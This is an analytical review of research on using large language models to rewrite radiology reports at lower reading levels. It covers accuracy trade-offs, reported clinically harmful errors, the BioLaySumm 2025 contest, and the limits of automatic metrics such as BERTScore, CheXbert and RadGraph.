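Lee and colleagues drew their reports from 5,687 CT and MRI examinations at one specialist hospital in early 2024. They randomly selected 50 reports by each of ten radiologists, all with at least five years' experience in their specialty. Half of the 500 reports covered chest or abdominal CTs, and half covered MRIs of the brain, neck, spine or joints. The team excluded X-rays because the hospital's X-ray reports were usually no more than three sentences long.

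The reports averaged 82 words, with an average reading grade of 13.4 across four readability formulas. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote each one for every grade from 1 to 17, which produced 8,500 versions. The prompt was "Transform this radiology report to reading grade level" followed by the grade number. The team wrote "transform" instead of "simplify" to discourage the model from cutting important details. They did not tell the model in the prompt that the reader would be a patient or ask it to keep every finding. The team had already removed the clinical background and the comparisons with earlier scans from the reports.

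Each radiologist then rated the versions of ten of their own reports, 100 reports in all. They gave one to five points for each of three criteria, for a maximum total of 15: whether the text kept the original meaning, whether it used words appropriately and accurately, and whether its grammar and structure were correct.

The radiologists repeated their ratings two months later, and the two rounds agreed well (0.81 for the total score and 0.88 for meaning, where 1 is perfect). But only one radiologist rated each report, so the study can't show whether two radiologists would agree.

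### Where the ratings and the scores fell

The radiologists' median total stayed at 15 from grade 13 to grade 17. Accuracy declined below grade 13. To find the lowest acceptable grade, Lee and colleagues counted a version as accurate if its total was at least 13, the median for grades 1 to 13. They set the PubMed-BERTScore cutoff the same way, at the median of 0.8505.

| | Grade 13 | Grade 12 | Grade 10 |
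|---|---|---|---|
| Versions that radiologists rated 13 or higher | 97% | – | 89% |
| Versions with a PubMed-BERTScore of at least 0.8505 | 95% | – | 68% |
| Median PubMed-BERTScore | 0.880 | 0.862 | – |

On both measures, grade 10 was the first level with a significantly smaller share of accurate versions than grade 13. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy was stable from grade 13 down to grade 11, and that grade 11 was the lowest level at which the model reliably kept reports accurate.

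From grade 13 to grade 17, the radiologists' accuracy ratings stayed flat, but the BERTScores fell. The BERTScores probably peaked at grade 13 because that level is closest to the original reports' average reading level, so the style was most similar to theirs.

The BERTScore threshold was also much stricter than the radiologists' at grade 10, with 32% of versions falling below it and only 11% below theirs. Even if that 32% included every version the radiologists rated as inaccurate, about two-thirds of it (21 of every 32 versions) would be versions they accepted.

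### Errors that could change a patient's care

Lee and colleagues looked more closely at the grade-7 versions of the 100 rated reports. In 20 of them, they found inaccuracies that could change the patient's follow-up, surgery or other treatment. Eight of the 20 replaced a specific term with one too general, seven left out crucial information and seven misstated information, with some reports containing more than one kind of error.

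The examples below come from the study. The team does not specify which of them belong to the 20.

| Type of error | Original | Lay version |
|---|---|---|
| Too general | Compression of the "spinal cord" | Pressure on the "nerves" |
| Too general | "Transient ischemic attack" | "Stroke" |
| Omission | Scan to check for "hepatic metastasis or other focal hepatic lesion" | "more pictures to see what it is" |
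| Wrong conversion | A slipped vertebra in the lower back | "Another neck bone" |
| Wrong conversion | Bleeding brain metastases | Benign spots of bleeding |

A transient ischemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that, unlike most strokes, leaves no lasting damage. The metastasis in the third row is a cancer that has spread to the liver. The lay version keeps the recommendation for another scan, but Lee and colleagues point out that a patient who doesn't know cancer is a possibility might treat the scan as optional. The last example is more serious than the distortion of tone they describe, since it turns cancer into a harmless finding.

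The "nerves" and "neck bone" errors come from a single spine report, which the team reproduces with three of its rewrites. The rewrites also contain errors that the team did not mark. In the original, bulging discs press on the spinal cord at two levels of the neck, but the grade-7 version includes only one, and it has "extra bone growth" in place of an overgrowth of soft tissue. The radiologist gave this version 2 out of 5 for meaning and a total of 10, or 11 in what appears to be the second round.

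The grade-13 version of the same report got 15 both times, so a radiologist evidently gave full marks to a version of their own report that played down an injury. It describes a partly dislocated joint at the top of the neck as "a minor misalignment", but the original gives no indication that the displacement, which is next to a fracture, is minor.

### Whether BERTScore could find the harmful versions

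The radiologists' ratings separated the harmful versions from the others fairly well. Flagging every grade-7 version with a total below 13 would have caught all 20 harmful ones and 12 of the 80 others, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 85%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues do not say who judged the potential for harm, and if the same radiologists did, the two judgments were not independent.

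Lee and colleagues do not compare the PubMed-BERTScores of the 20 harmful versions with those of the other 80, so their data don't show that the metric can identify a harmful version. Its average falls as the average rating falls, but this could happen just because simpler texts share less vocabulary with the original and also contain more errors.

BERTScore would probably be poor at detecting a one-word error such as "neck" for "back". In an 80-word report, if the best match for one word drops from 0.95 to 0.80, recall falls by 0.15 ÷ 80, or about 0.002. The middle half of the grade-13 versions had PubMed-BERTScores between 0.870 and 0.893, a range more than ten times as large as that drop. Changing "back" to "neck" would also slightly alter the embeddings of nearby words, but the total effect could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. This fits Palau and colleagues'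 finding that reversing a negation lowered BERTScore no more than swapping in synonyms did.

### Is grade 11 the lower limit?

The limit depends strongly on what counts as accurate. A version that scores 3 out of 5 for meaning still reaches the cut-off score of 13 if its word choice and grammar are perfect. When Lee and colleagues compared the ratings directly instead of counting the versions that met the cut-off, accuracy was already significantly lower at grade 12 than at grade 13. Both medians given for this comparison are 5, so the ratings must be for one of the five-point criteria, and at least a quarter of the grade 12 versions scored 3 or lower.

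The BERTScore result is harder to explain. At grade 12, a quarter of the versions scored 0.8502 or lower, just below the threshold of 0.8505, while at grade 13 only 5% were below it. A difference this large should have been significant in a sample of 100 reports, let alone 500, yet the study reports grade 10 as the first level with a significant difference. By a stricter standard, the same data could put the limit at grade 13, where GPT-4 Turbo has hardly simplified anything.

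Even grade 11 may not be much easier for patients. On the Flesch–Kincaid formula alone, the originals averaged grade 11.7.

Other studies had the opposite result. In the research that Alabed and colleagues pooled, lay versions typically scored around grade 7 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, and clinicians still rated their accuracy at an average of 4.45 out of 5. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a high average can include a minority of bad versions. If the 68 grade-7 versions that passed in Lee and colleagues' study had all scored 5 for meaning and the other 32 had scored 3, the average would have been 4.36.

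The difference in serious error rates is harder to reconcile, at 20% here compared with a pooled 0.9% from two studies. Lee and colleagues defined serious errors broadly, as any inaccuracy that could change a patient's management. Their sample was also difficult, since only five of the 100 rated reports had no abnormal findings, and normal scans offer fewer chances for a serious mistake.

The choice of raters could have biased the results in either direction. Radiologists know what they meant in their own reports, so they may notice a lost nuance that a colleague would overlook, but they may also prefer their own wording. They could hardly have rated the versions blind, because the reading level is obvious from the text. The criterion for word choice may also have penalized plain language that a patient would welcome. Stylistic preference can't be the whole explanation, though, because writing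 "neck" instead of "lower back" is an error in any style.

### How much the prompt matters

*Generating colloquial radiology reports with large language models* (Tang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against a fixed limit. The study used Claude 1.3, an older model than GPT-4 Turbo, to rewrite 100 brain and spine imaging reports for four reading levels. The basic prompt included five sample translations by a radiologist. For the improved prompt, a program extracted the medical terms from the report and asked the model to define each one in simple language. The program then added these definitions and the reason for the scan to the prompt.

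The team had noticed that the basic prompt could turn "hematoma" into "blood clot", and hoped that separate questions about each term would prevent such mistakes. A radiologist marked each translation as accurate or inaccurate. The results for the findings section were:

| Target level | Basic prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | 60% accurate | 83% accurate |
| Eighth grade | 65% | 88% |
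| Twelfth grade | 68% | 87% |
| College | 69% | 87% |

The improved prompt raised accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points. Raising the target reading level from fifth grade to college added only 9 points with the basic prompt and 4 with the improved one. The improved prompt's fifth-grade translations were more accurate than the basic prompt's college-level translations. At eighth grade, the share of potentially harmful translations of the findings dropped from 36% with the basic prompt to 10% with the improved one.

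Tang and colleagues concluded that eighth grade offers the best balance, because accuracy barely improved above it. The measured reading grade, averaged across five readability formulas, was between 6.6 and 10.0 for every combination of prompt and level, so even the college-level translations were below Lee and colleagues' limit of 11. Still, a tool that produces harmful text one time in ten is not ready for unsupervised use, as Tang and colleagues also concluded.

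A prompt that asks for a grade level also doesn't guarantee text at that level. In Lee and colleagues' spine example, the version for grade 7 averaged 8.0 on the readability formulas, and the version for grade 11 averaged 10.4. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of studies on patient leaflets, found that GPT-4 reached a sixth-grade target in 8 of 12 attempts but a fifth-grade target in only 2 of 7.

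Simplified text can still be fairly difficult if the prompt doesn't specify a grade level. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, radiology reports went from grade 13.7 to 11.3 when the prompt only asked the model to simplify, and to 6.2 when it asked for fifth grade.

### Simpler words often need more of them

Length may also explain the errors at low grades. In Lee and colleagues' study, median word counts rose with the requested grade until about grade 13. The original spine report had 81 words, and the simplified versions had 141 at grade 7, 200 at grade 11 and 220 at grade 13. GPT-4 Turbo therefore used the fewest words at low grades, where it most needed extra words to replace technical terms such as "metastasis" with plain explanations.

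The liver example shows the detail this loses. The 28-word original describes a new, irregular 2.7 cm lesion and recommends an MRI or ultrasound scan. The 20-word grade-7 version is "There's a new bump in part 3 of your liver," followed by the sentence about more pictures. A fuller version could be, "There is a new spot in your liver. It is about an inch wide. It could be cancer that has spread, or it could be something else. You need an MRI or an ultrasound scan to find out."

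This version has 38 words and a Flesch–Kincaid grade of about 2.4. It omits the lesion's exact position and appearance but keeps its size, the possible metastasis and the types of scan. Reaching a low reading grade didn't require leaving out the cancer here, though one short report is little evidence about complicated ones. Lee and colleagues describe grade 11 as a limit of the technology at the time and consider grade 7 a better goal. In the meantime, they recommend giving patients both a simple summary and a more detailed version.

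### Results with other models

The closest replication is *Readability versus accuracy in LLM-transformed radiology reports* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included some of the same researchers. They had Google's Gemini rewrite 500 reports from academic and community hospitals for grades 7 to 17. The reports covered five types of imaging, and radiologists, other physicians and laypeople rated the rewrites. Errors again increased at lower grade levels, so the trade-off is not limited to GPT-4 Turbo or to one hospital.

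The raters' overall preference, which is distinct from their judgment of accuracy, peaked at grade 16, well above the earlier limit. But radiologists and laypeople had different priorities. Accuracy ratings predicted radiologists' preferences very strongly, with an odds ratio of 30.3, where 1 means no effect. For laypeople, the odds ratio was only 2.2 for accuracy, close to the 2.0 for readability. The high preferred grade in the pooled ratings is therefore weak evidence about the level that suits patients.

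More recent results are mixed. AuntMinnie's *LLM could help translate radiology reports for patients* describes a study in which raters found emergency reports simplified by OpenAI's o1 accurate and clear. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians found no major clinical errors but preferred the radiologists' text in 74% of their evaluations. Lee and colleagues had excluded mammograms because their reports are already well structured, so breast imaging may be an easier test. *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, by contrast, found incorrect and potentially harmful statements in simplified CT reports on lung and colorectal cancer.

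These results don't establish a new minimum grade. That would require testing a current model on the same reports at several reading levels, with a prompt to include every finding and raters who did not write the original reports.

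## The BioLaySumm 2025 contest and its clinical-finding scores

BioLaySumm, a contest in writing plain-language summaries of biomedical texts, added radiology reports in 2025. Lee and colleagues had ten radiologists rate the lay versions of 100 reports, but the contest had thousands of test reports and needed automatic scoring. The organizers used word-overlap, embedding and readability scores, along with two clinical-finding scores, CheXbert-F1 and RadGraph-F1, which compare the medical findings extracted from two texts.

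### The task and the ranking

Teams received original reports paired with lay versions, then had to write lay versions of new reports. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task on Lay Summarization*, describe the four report collections:

| Collection | Examinations | Training reports | Test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Chest X-rays, Spain | 116,847 | 7,130 |
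| BIMCV-COVID19+ | X-rays and CT scans of COVID-19 patients, Spain | 31,364 | 3,221 |
| Open-i | Chest X-rays | 2,243 | 186 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays, Boston | 45,000 | 500 |

The open track used the first three collections, and the closed track added MIMIC-CXR. Each closed-track score is the average of two values, apparently one for the three public collections and one for MIMIC-CXR. If so, the 500 MIMIC-CXR reports had the same weight as the other 10,537 combined.

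The organizers calculated ten scores in three groups:

- **Relevance:** ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, all measured against a reference lay version.
- **Readability:** the Flesch–Kincaid grade and two similar formulas, Dale–Chall, which counts unfamiliar words, and Coleman–Liau, which counts letters.
- **Clinical:** CheXbert-F1 and RadGraph-F1, also measured against the reference.

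These scores have different scales, so the organizers applied min-max normalization to each one:

normalized score = (score − lowest score in the contest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The organizers rescaled each score so that the best system got 1 and the worst got 0. For readability, this meant subtracting the result from 1, because a lower grade is better. They then averaged the scores within each of the three groups and ranked the systems by the average across groups.

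Normalization can make a tiny difference count for as much as a large one. The open-track table has only two teams, AEHRC and KHU_LDI, so normalizing turns every score into 0 or 1. AEHRC's BLEU lead, 46.1 to 28.7, was worth 1/15 of the total because relevance has five scores. KHU_LDI's lead of 0.02 of a grade on Dale–Chall was worth 1/9 because readability has only three.

### How CheXbert labels a report

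Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) built CheXbert, a program that checks a chest X-ray report for 14 items. Twelve are abnormalities, such as pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion. The other two are support devices (such as tubes) and "no finding". CheXbert labels each abnormality or device as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means the report doesn't mention it. "No finding" can only be positive or blank.

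Smit and colleagues first trained CheXbert on labels from an older program that used word lists and grammatical rules, then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled. They also translated these 1,000 reports into German and back to give the model more varied wording.

On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert's average F1 against a radiologist's labels was 0.798, almost as high as a second radiologist's 0.805. Its F1 ranged from 0.940 for atelectasis to 0.534 for "pleural other", a catch-all category for the lining of the lungs. It was also fairly low, at 0.664, for "lung lesion", which covers nodules and masses, so CheXbert is less reliable on some findings that might turn out to be cancer.

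A program compares two texts by labeling both and calculating F1 from the labels. Suppose a reference mentions fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and possible pneumonia, and rules out a pneumothorax. A new lay version mentions the fluid and states that the patient has pneumonia, but leaves out the rest.

| Finding | Reference | New lay version |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Positive | Positive |
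| Enlarged heart | Positive | Blank |
| Pneumonia | Uncertain | Positive |
| Pneumothorax | Negative | Blank |

If only positive labels count, the new version and the reference each have two positives and share one, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. If the program treats "uncertain" as positive, precision rises to 2/2 and recall to 2/3, so F1 is 0.8, and the false certainty about pneumonia doesn't lower the score. Dropping "no pneumothorax" doesn't lower the score under either rule, because neither "negative" nor "blank" counts as a positive.

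CheXbert can therefore recognize negation and uncertainty that the final score ignores. Xiao and colleagues do not specify which rule the contest used. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that studies also differ in whether they score all 14 items or only five common ones, and in how they average. A micro-average pools all the labels, so common findings dominate, while a macro-average calculates F1 for each finding and weights the findings equally.

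### How RadGraph compares findings

CheXbert's labels don't include a finding's location or size. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) presents a more detailed method, in which a program marks words in the report as entities, which are either body parts or observations, and links them with relations. It labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The three relations are "modify", "located at" and "suggestive of".

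In "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax", the program would ideally find five entities and three relations:

| Entity | Type | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| small | Observation, present | Modifies "effusion" |
| left | Anatomy | Modifies "pleural" |
| pleural | Anatomy | – |
| effusion | Observation, present | Located at "pleural" |
| pneumothorax | Observation, absent | – |

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how RadGraph-F1 compares two such lists. Entities match if they have the same text and type, and relations match if they have the same type and connect the same entities. RadGraph-F1 is the average of the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations.

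If a second report has "right" instead of "left", four of the five entities and two of the three relations still match. The entity and relation F1 values are 0.80 and 0.67, so RadGraph-F1 is 0.73. If the second report instead has "Pneumothorax" where the first has "No pneumothorax", one entity changes type but all the relations still match, and the score is 0.90. Reversing a finding therefore lowers the score less than naming the wrong side does. Either drop would be much smaller in a full report, which has many more entities.

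Jain and colleagues trained the program on 500 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had marked by hand. It identified relations with an F1 of 0.82 on new reports from the same hospital and 0.73 on reports from Stanford. Radiologists also agreed with each other less on the Stanford reports (0.75, compared with 0.95), so those reports were probably harder to mark consistently.

### One wrong reference in the scoring

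Xiao and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4o writes and checks the lay versions, to make the references for all four collections. A high relevance score therefore means that a system's text resembles GPT-4o's.

The nipple-shadow report from MIMIC-CXR shows how an error in a reference could affect the results. The radiologist wrote that the spots "could represent nipple shadows", but GPT-4o's final version made this "most likely just shadows from nipples". Suppose this version were a reference in the contest, and one team submitted an exact copy while another restored the doubt:

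| Submitted sentence | Faithful to the original | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of GPT-4o's sentence, with "are most likely just shadows from nipples" | No | 1 | 1 |
| Same sentence, but with "could be shadows from nipples" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The copy would also get full marks for similarity and on both clinical scores, because identical texts have identical embeddings and findings. The faithful sentence could at best tie on these scores. It would do better only on Flesch–Kincaid grade, at about 4.9 instead of 6.0, because it is two words shorter.

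Comparing the sentences with the original might not expose the error either, because CheXbert has no category for nipple shadows and RadGraph has only one level of uncertainty, which could cover both "could be" and "most likely".

The winning team's paper, *AEHRC at BioLaySumm 2025* (Zhang, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), includes a less serious example. A radiology report mentions "consolidation", which the reference translates as "thickening". The team's system wrote "solid areas", which is closer to the radiologist's meaning but doesn't match the reference.

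Another team's results show that a system's scores can change a lot when it sees the references' style. In *5cNLP at BioLaySumm2025*, Lossio-Ventura, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the same task with three different prompts, two of which included original reports with their lay references.

| Prompt | BLEU | Similarity | CheXbert-F1 | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.8 | 0.840 | 0.697 | 0.257 |
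| Five random examples | 25.0 | 0.859 | 0.716 | 0.287 |
| Examples from similar reports | 28.3 | 0.872 | 0.750 | 0.317 |

All four scores rose with random examples and further with similar ones. The examples may have helped GPT-4.1 keep more of the findings, or they may have led it to write more like GPT-4o. Either would raise the scores, so telling them apart would require comparing the output with the original reports.

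### What the closed-track ranking rewards

The closed-track table includes three teams and two baselines. The baselines are models that the organizers trained themselves, for comparison.

| Rank | System | BLEU | Similarity | Flesch–Kincaid grade | CheXbert-F1 | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AEHRC | 39.0 | 0.894 | 7.6 | 0.777 | 0.377 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 baseline | 25.7 | 0.854 | 6.4 | 0.779 | 0.291 |
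| 3 | 5cNLP | 28.3 | 0.872 | 8.0 | 0.750 | 0.317 |
| 4 | Llama 3 baseline | 25.2 | 0.847 | 6.8 | 0.806 | 0.286 |
| 5 | CUTN_Bio | 14.9 | 0.798 | 7.4 | 0.704 | 0.216 |

The Llama baseline had the best CheXbert-F1 but came fourth overall. CheXbert-F1 makes up only a sixth of the total score. The relevance group makes up a third and RadGraph-F1 another sixth, so half of the total depends largely on how closely the wording matches GPT-4o's.

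AEHRC's system was well suited to the contest's scoring. Zhang, Chandra and colleagues trained T5-large, a fairly small language model, on 150,454 pairs of original reports and references, and chose which model to submit by its BERTScore against the references. AEHRC led on all five relevance scores and on RadGraph-F1. Without RadGraph-F1, leaving CheXbert-F1 as the only clinical score, AEHRC would still come first, with a total of about 0.75 to the Llama baseline's 0.70.

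The order below first place is less certain. Applying the organizers' formula to the published scores puts the Llama baseline second, with a total of 0.61, ahead of the Qwen baseline and 5cNLP, which both have about 0.51. The Llama baseline's Dale–Chall grade is 8.53, the same as CUTN_Bio's in the next row, which suggests a copying error. If the true grade were about 9.9 or higher, the formula would give the published order. The organizers may instead have normalized the scores over submissions that the table leaves out.

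The ranking also depends on which systems enter. Without CUTN_Bio, which scored lowest on every relevance and clinical measure, 5cNLP would overtake the Qwen baseline with no change to either system's output. A normalized total can show which system did better in a particular contest, but a hospital can't use it as a pass mark.

The Llama baseline's lead on CheXbert-F1 doesn't prove that it was the most faithful system. The organizers trained their baselines on the contest's data, which included MIMIC-CXR, whereas AEHRC trained only on the three public collections. AEHRC's own paper shows how much this may have mattered:

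| AEHRC's system | Open track | Closed track, as reported by the team |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45.6 | 32.1 |
| Similarity | 0.889 | 0.895 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.400 | 0.348 |
| CheXbert-F1 | 0.856 | 0.682 |

The average of the two columns is close to the closed-track result in the official table, so the second column is probably for MIMIC-CXR alone. But Zhang, Chandra and colleagues interpret that column as a mixture of all four collections. Either way, CheXbert-F1 fell by 0.17 while embedding similarity rose slightly. A department monitoring only similarity would have had no warning that the system might be missing findings in reports from a new hospital.

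CheXbert-F1 can also be insensitive to large differences in wording. Two systems in *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026), which used the contest's data, had ROUGE scores of 0.36 and 0.53 but CheXbert-F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.93. This insensitivity is useful if both systems kept the findings, but not if they differed in details that CheXbert doesn't label.

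### Agreement with human ratings

Zhao and colleagues tested the clinical-finding scores in the same experiment where people estimated how many sentences of a computer-generated report matched the reference in meaning. They also tested RadCliQ, which combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and a comparison of CheXbert embeddings, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. RadCliQ's developers chose the weights to fit radiologists' judgments of professional reports.

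Zhao and colleagues report these Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

| Score | Professional reports | Lay reports |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.533 | 0.534 |
| METEOR | 0.527 | 0.586 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.559 | 0.601 |
| CheXbert-F1 | 0.570 | 0.600 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.521 | 0.652 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.613 | 0.719 |

RadCliQ did best on both kinds of report. For lay reports, the squared correlation shows that a straight-line relationship with RadCliQ accounts for about 52% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 29% for BLEU-1.

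The three raters were linguistics and medical PhD students, and most were not clinicians. Their agreement on lay reports was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They counted matching sentences, so a missing remark about old rib fractures affected the count as much as a missing recommendation for a CT scan.

The ratings also come from a different task. The program had written its reports directly from X-ray images, so it could miss a finding or describe something that wasn't there. An LLM that simplifies an existing report starts with the correct findings, and its lay versions probably differ less from one another. Correlations tend to be weaker when the texts vary less, so the correlation for lay versions may be lower than 0.719.

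The individual scores performed differently when compared with radiologists' ratings of professional reports. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review, describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 matched the radiologists' ratings more reliably, while BLEU and an F1 score from the older program on which CheXbert is based did not align with them. CheXbert-F1's fairly good agreement with Zhao and colleagues' raters (0.600) is therefore weak evidence that radiologists would agree with it.

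### Why RadGraph gives lay versions low scores

An appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper gives clinical-finding scores for lay reports by GPT-4o, Kimi and DeepSeek. It includes three versions of RadGraph-F1, and the first is always the highest.

| Lay reports | CheXbert accuracy | CheXbert micro-F1 | CheXbert macro-F1 | RadGraph-F1, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.576 | 0.076 | 0.026 |
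| MIMIC-CXR, Kimi, basic prompt | 0.771 | 0.602 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Kimi, prompt with examples | 0.846 | 0.776 | 0.138 | 0.028 |
| PadChest, Kimi, basic prompt | 0.918 | 0.655 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| PadChest, Kimi, prompt with examples | 0.940 | 0.748 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| PadChest, DeepSeek, basic prompt | 0.945 | 0.746 | 0.074 | 0.095 |
| PadChest, DeepSeek, prompt with examples | 0.937 | 0.736 | 0.073 | 0.153 |

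As with BLEU, the team probably compared these reports with the originals, because GPT-4o's row would have scores of 1 if its lay versions had been the references.

A faithful lay version could get a low RadGraph score even if the program recognized every finding in it. Suppose the lay version of "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax" is "There is a little fluid around your left lung. There is no collapsed lung." If RadGraph correctly marks "little", "fluid", "left", "lung", "collapsed" and the second "lung", only "left" matches an entity in the original. The entity F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 6), or 0.18, and no relations match, so RadGraph-F1 is 0.09, which is in the same range as the scores in the table. Those scores may also be low because RadGraph was trained on professional reports and doesn't recognize findings in plain language.

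Other results also point to the matching rule. In the contest, where both texts were in plain language, RadGraph-F1 ranged from 0.216 to 0.402, so the program evidently finds entities in lay text. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives a typical range of 0.15 to 0.49 for programs that write professional reports from X-rays. In the PadChest rows, the DeepSeek reports with the highest RadGraph-F1 also had the highest BLEU and were the hardest to read. They had no better CheXbert accuracy than the other DeepSeek reports, so the extra RadGraph matches probably came from copied terms.

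CheXbert doesn't have this problem, because "fluid around the lung" and "pleural effusion" can receive the same label. Its high accuracy can be misleading, though, because accuracy counts agreement on findings that neither text mentions, and most reports mention few of the 14. If an original has two positive findings and the lay version omits both, the other 12 labels can still match, which gives 86% accuracy and an F1 of zero.

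The macro-F1 scores suggest something like this happened. A macro-F1 of 0.060 over 14 categories means the 14 F1 scores add up to only 0.84. One common category, perhaps "no finding", could account for nearly all of that. Some categories may have scored zero because none of the test reports contained them, and the appendix doesn't give the number of reports.

CheXbert's results are better evidence that these programs miss lay wording. When people checked a sample of GPT-4o's sentence translations, they accepted over 98%. If GPT-4o's full lay reports were nearly as good, CheXbert should have given them mostly the same labels as the originals, but the micro-F1 was only 0.576. Either the lay reports were much worse than the sentence check suggests, or CheXbert often mislabeled them.

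CheXbert can cope with some unfamiliar wording. Smit and colleagues found that even a version trained only on the older program's labels could recognize "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of "cardiomegaly", although the older program could not. A lay phrase such as "your heart is bigger than normal" is further from the clinical term than a misspelling is. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own collection of reports, and describes another labeling program built with an LLM. A hospital could test CheXbert by asking clinicians to label a few hundred lay versions and comparing their labels with the program's.

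### What a fixed list of findings leaves out

If CheXbert labeled every lay version correctly, a hospital could run it on both the original and the lay version and flag any report whose labels differed. This would catch a pneumothorax finding switched between present and absent. If the program compared all four labels instead of only the positives, it would also catch a possible pneumonia rewritten as certain. It would miss an effusion described on the right instead of the left, or a nodule size changed from 6 millimeters to 6 centimeters, because the labels would stay the same.

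CheXbert's list of categories also leaves out many conditions. Jain and colleagues note that PadChest, one of the contest's collections, has labels for 174 findings, 19 differential diagnoses and 104 body locations. In an example that Zhang, Chandra and colleagues reproduce, the original report mentions coronary artery disease, significant scoliosis (a curved spine), a stretched aorta that is wider in its descending part, thickening of the right pleura and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Only the pleural thickening clearly fits a CheXbert category, "pleural other", which has the lowest F1 of all the categories.

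The team's two models made different mistakes on this report. Llama reduced the coronary artery disease to "heart problems" and left out that the scoliosis was significant. T5 kept both details but no longer specified which part of the aorta was wide. Zhang, Chandra and colleagues judged T5's version more consistent with the reference but do not mention the aorta. CheXbert has no label for coronary disease or scoliosis and cannot record which part of the aorta is affected, so it could miss all three errors.

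RadGraph can record many more conditions than CheXbert, as well as sides and sizes, but neither program covers recommendations. "Repeat CT in 12 months" is not one of CheXbert's 14 items, and it doesn't fit RadGraph's entity types, which are observations and parts of the body. A lay version could omit the follow-up scan and still have a perfect CheXbert-F1. Most of CheXbert's list would be irrelevant to brain MRI or knee X-ray reports, so a hospital would need a different list for those.

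## Checking each statement against the original with entailment models and LLM judges

In a statement-by-statement check, a program or a person extracts the statements from the original report and the simplified version, then checks each one against the other text. Unlike CheXbert, this method needs no fixed list of findings, so it can also cover recommendations. It doesn't need a reference simplification either, because it compares the simplified version with the original report.

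### A three-sentence report checked in both directions

The check relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Both lungs have partly collapsed" entails "The left lung has partly collapsed", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

The procedure has four steps:

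1. Split the lay version into claims that each state one thing.
2. Find the passage in the original that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or absent.
4. Split the original into single findings and check in the same way whether the lay version conveys each one.

An invented report reads, "Small nodule in the left lung, likely benign. No pleural effusion. Repeat CT in 12 months." An LLM might rewrite it as "There is a small spot in your left lung, which is harmless. There is some fluid around your lungs. Spots like this are common."

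| Claim in the lay version | Passage in the original | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small spot in your left lung | "Small nodule in the left lung" | Supported |
| The spot is harmless | "likely benign" | Absent |
| There is some fluid around your lungs | "No pleural effusion" | Contradicted |
| Spots like this are common | None | Absent |

| Finding in the original | Passage in the lay version | Label |
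|---|---|---|
| Small nodule in the left lung | "a small spot in your left lung" | Supported |
| The nodule is likely benign | "harmless" | Supported |
| No pleural effusion | "some fluid around your lungs" | Contradicted |
| Repeat CT in 12 months | None | Absent |

The original report supports one of the lay version's four claims, and the lay version conveys two of the original's four findings. *MAIRA-2* (2024), which uses this method to score computer-written professional reports, calls these shares logical precision and logical recall. They correspond to support and coverage in sentence matching, but use entailment instead of a similarity threshold.

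Suppose a report calls a nodule "likely benign" and the simplified version calls it "harmless". "Likely benign" leaves some doubt, so it doesn't entail "harmless", but a program could reasonably accept that a harmless nodule is also likely benign. If the simplified version instead said "might be harmless", it would pass the check of its claims against the report but fail the check of the report's findings against it. A program that checks in only one direction will therefore miss either false certainty or exaggerated doubt.

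Adding up the errors from both tables would count the fluid twice. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, avoid this by counting contradictions in one direction only:

discrepancies = contradicted claims + absent claims + absent findings

The example has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 discrepancies. Huang and colleagues add up probabilities instead of whole labels, so a doubtful case counts as a fraction of a discrepancy.

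These checks also need rules for borderline cases. *RadFlag* (2024), a method for finding invented content in reports that AI systems write from images, labels "mild" as partly entailed when the radiologist's report says "moderate". It accepts normal findings that the radiologist's report doesn't mention, because radiologists often leave them out. Under this rule, a simplified report could add "Your heart looks healthy" and pass even if the original didn't mention the heart. That may be acceptable in a draft for a radiologist, but not in a text for a patient.

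Splitting the texts into single facts can introduce errors too. In *FactEHR* (2024), LLMs did this with clinical notes, and for many notes the lists of facts left out large parts of the source. If a finding is left out at this stage, the program never checks whether the lay version conveys it.

### How SummaC and FENICE produce a score

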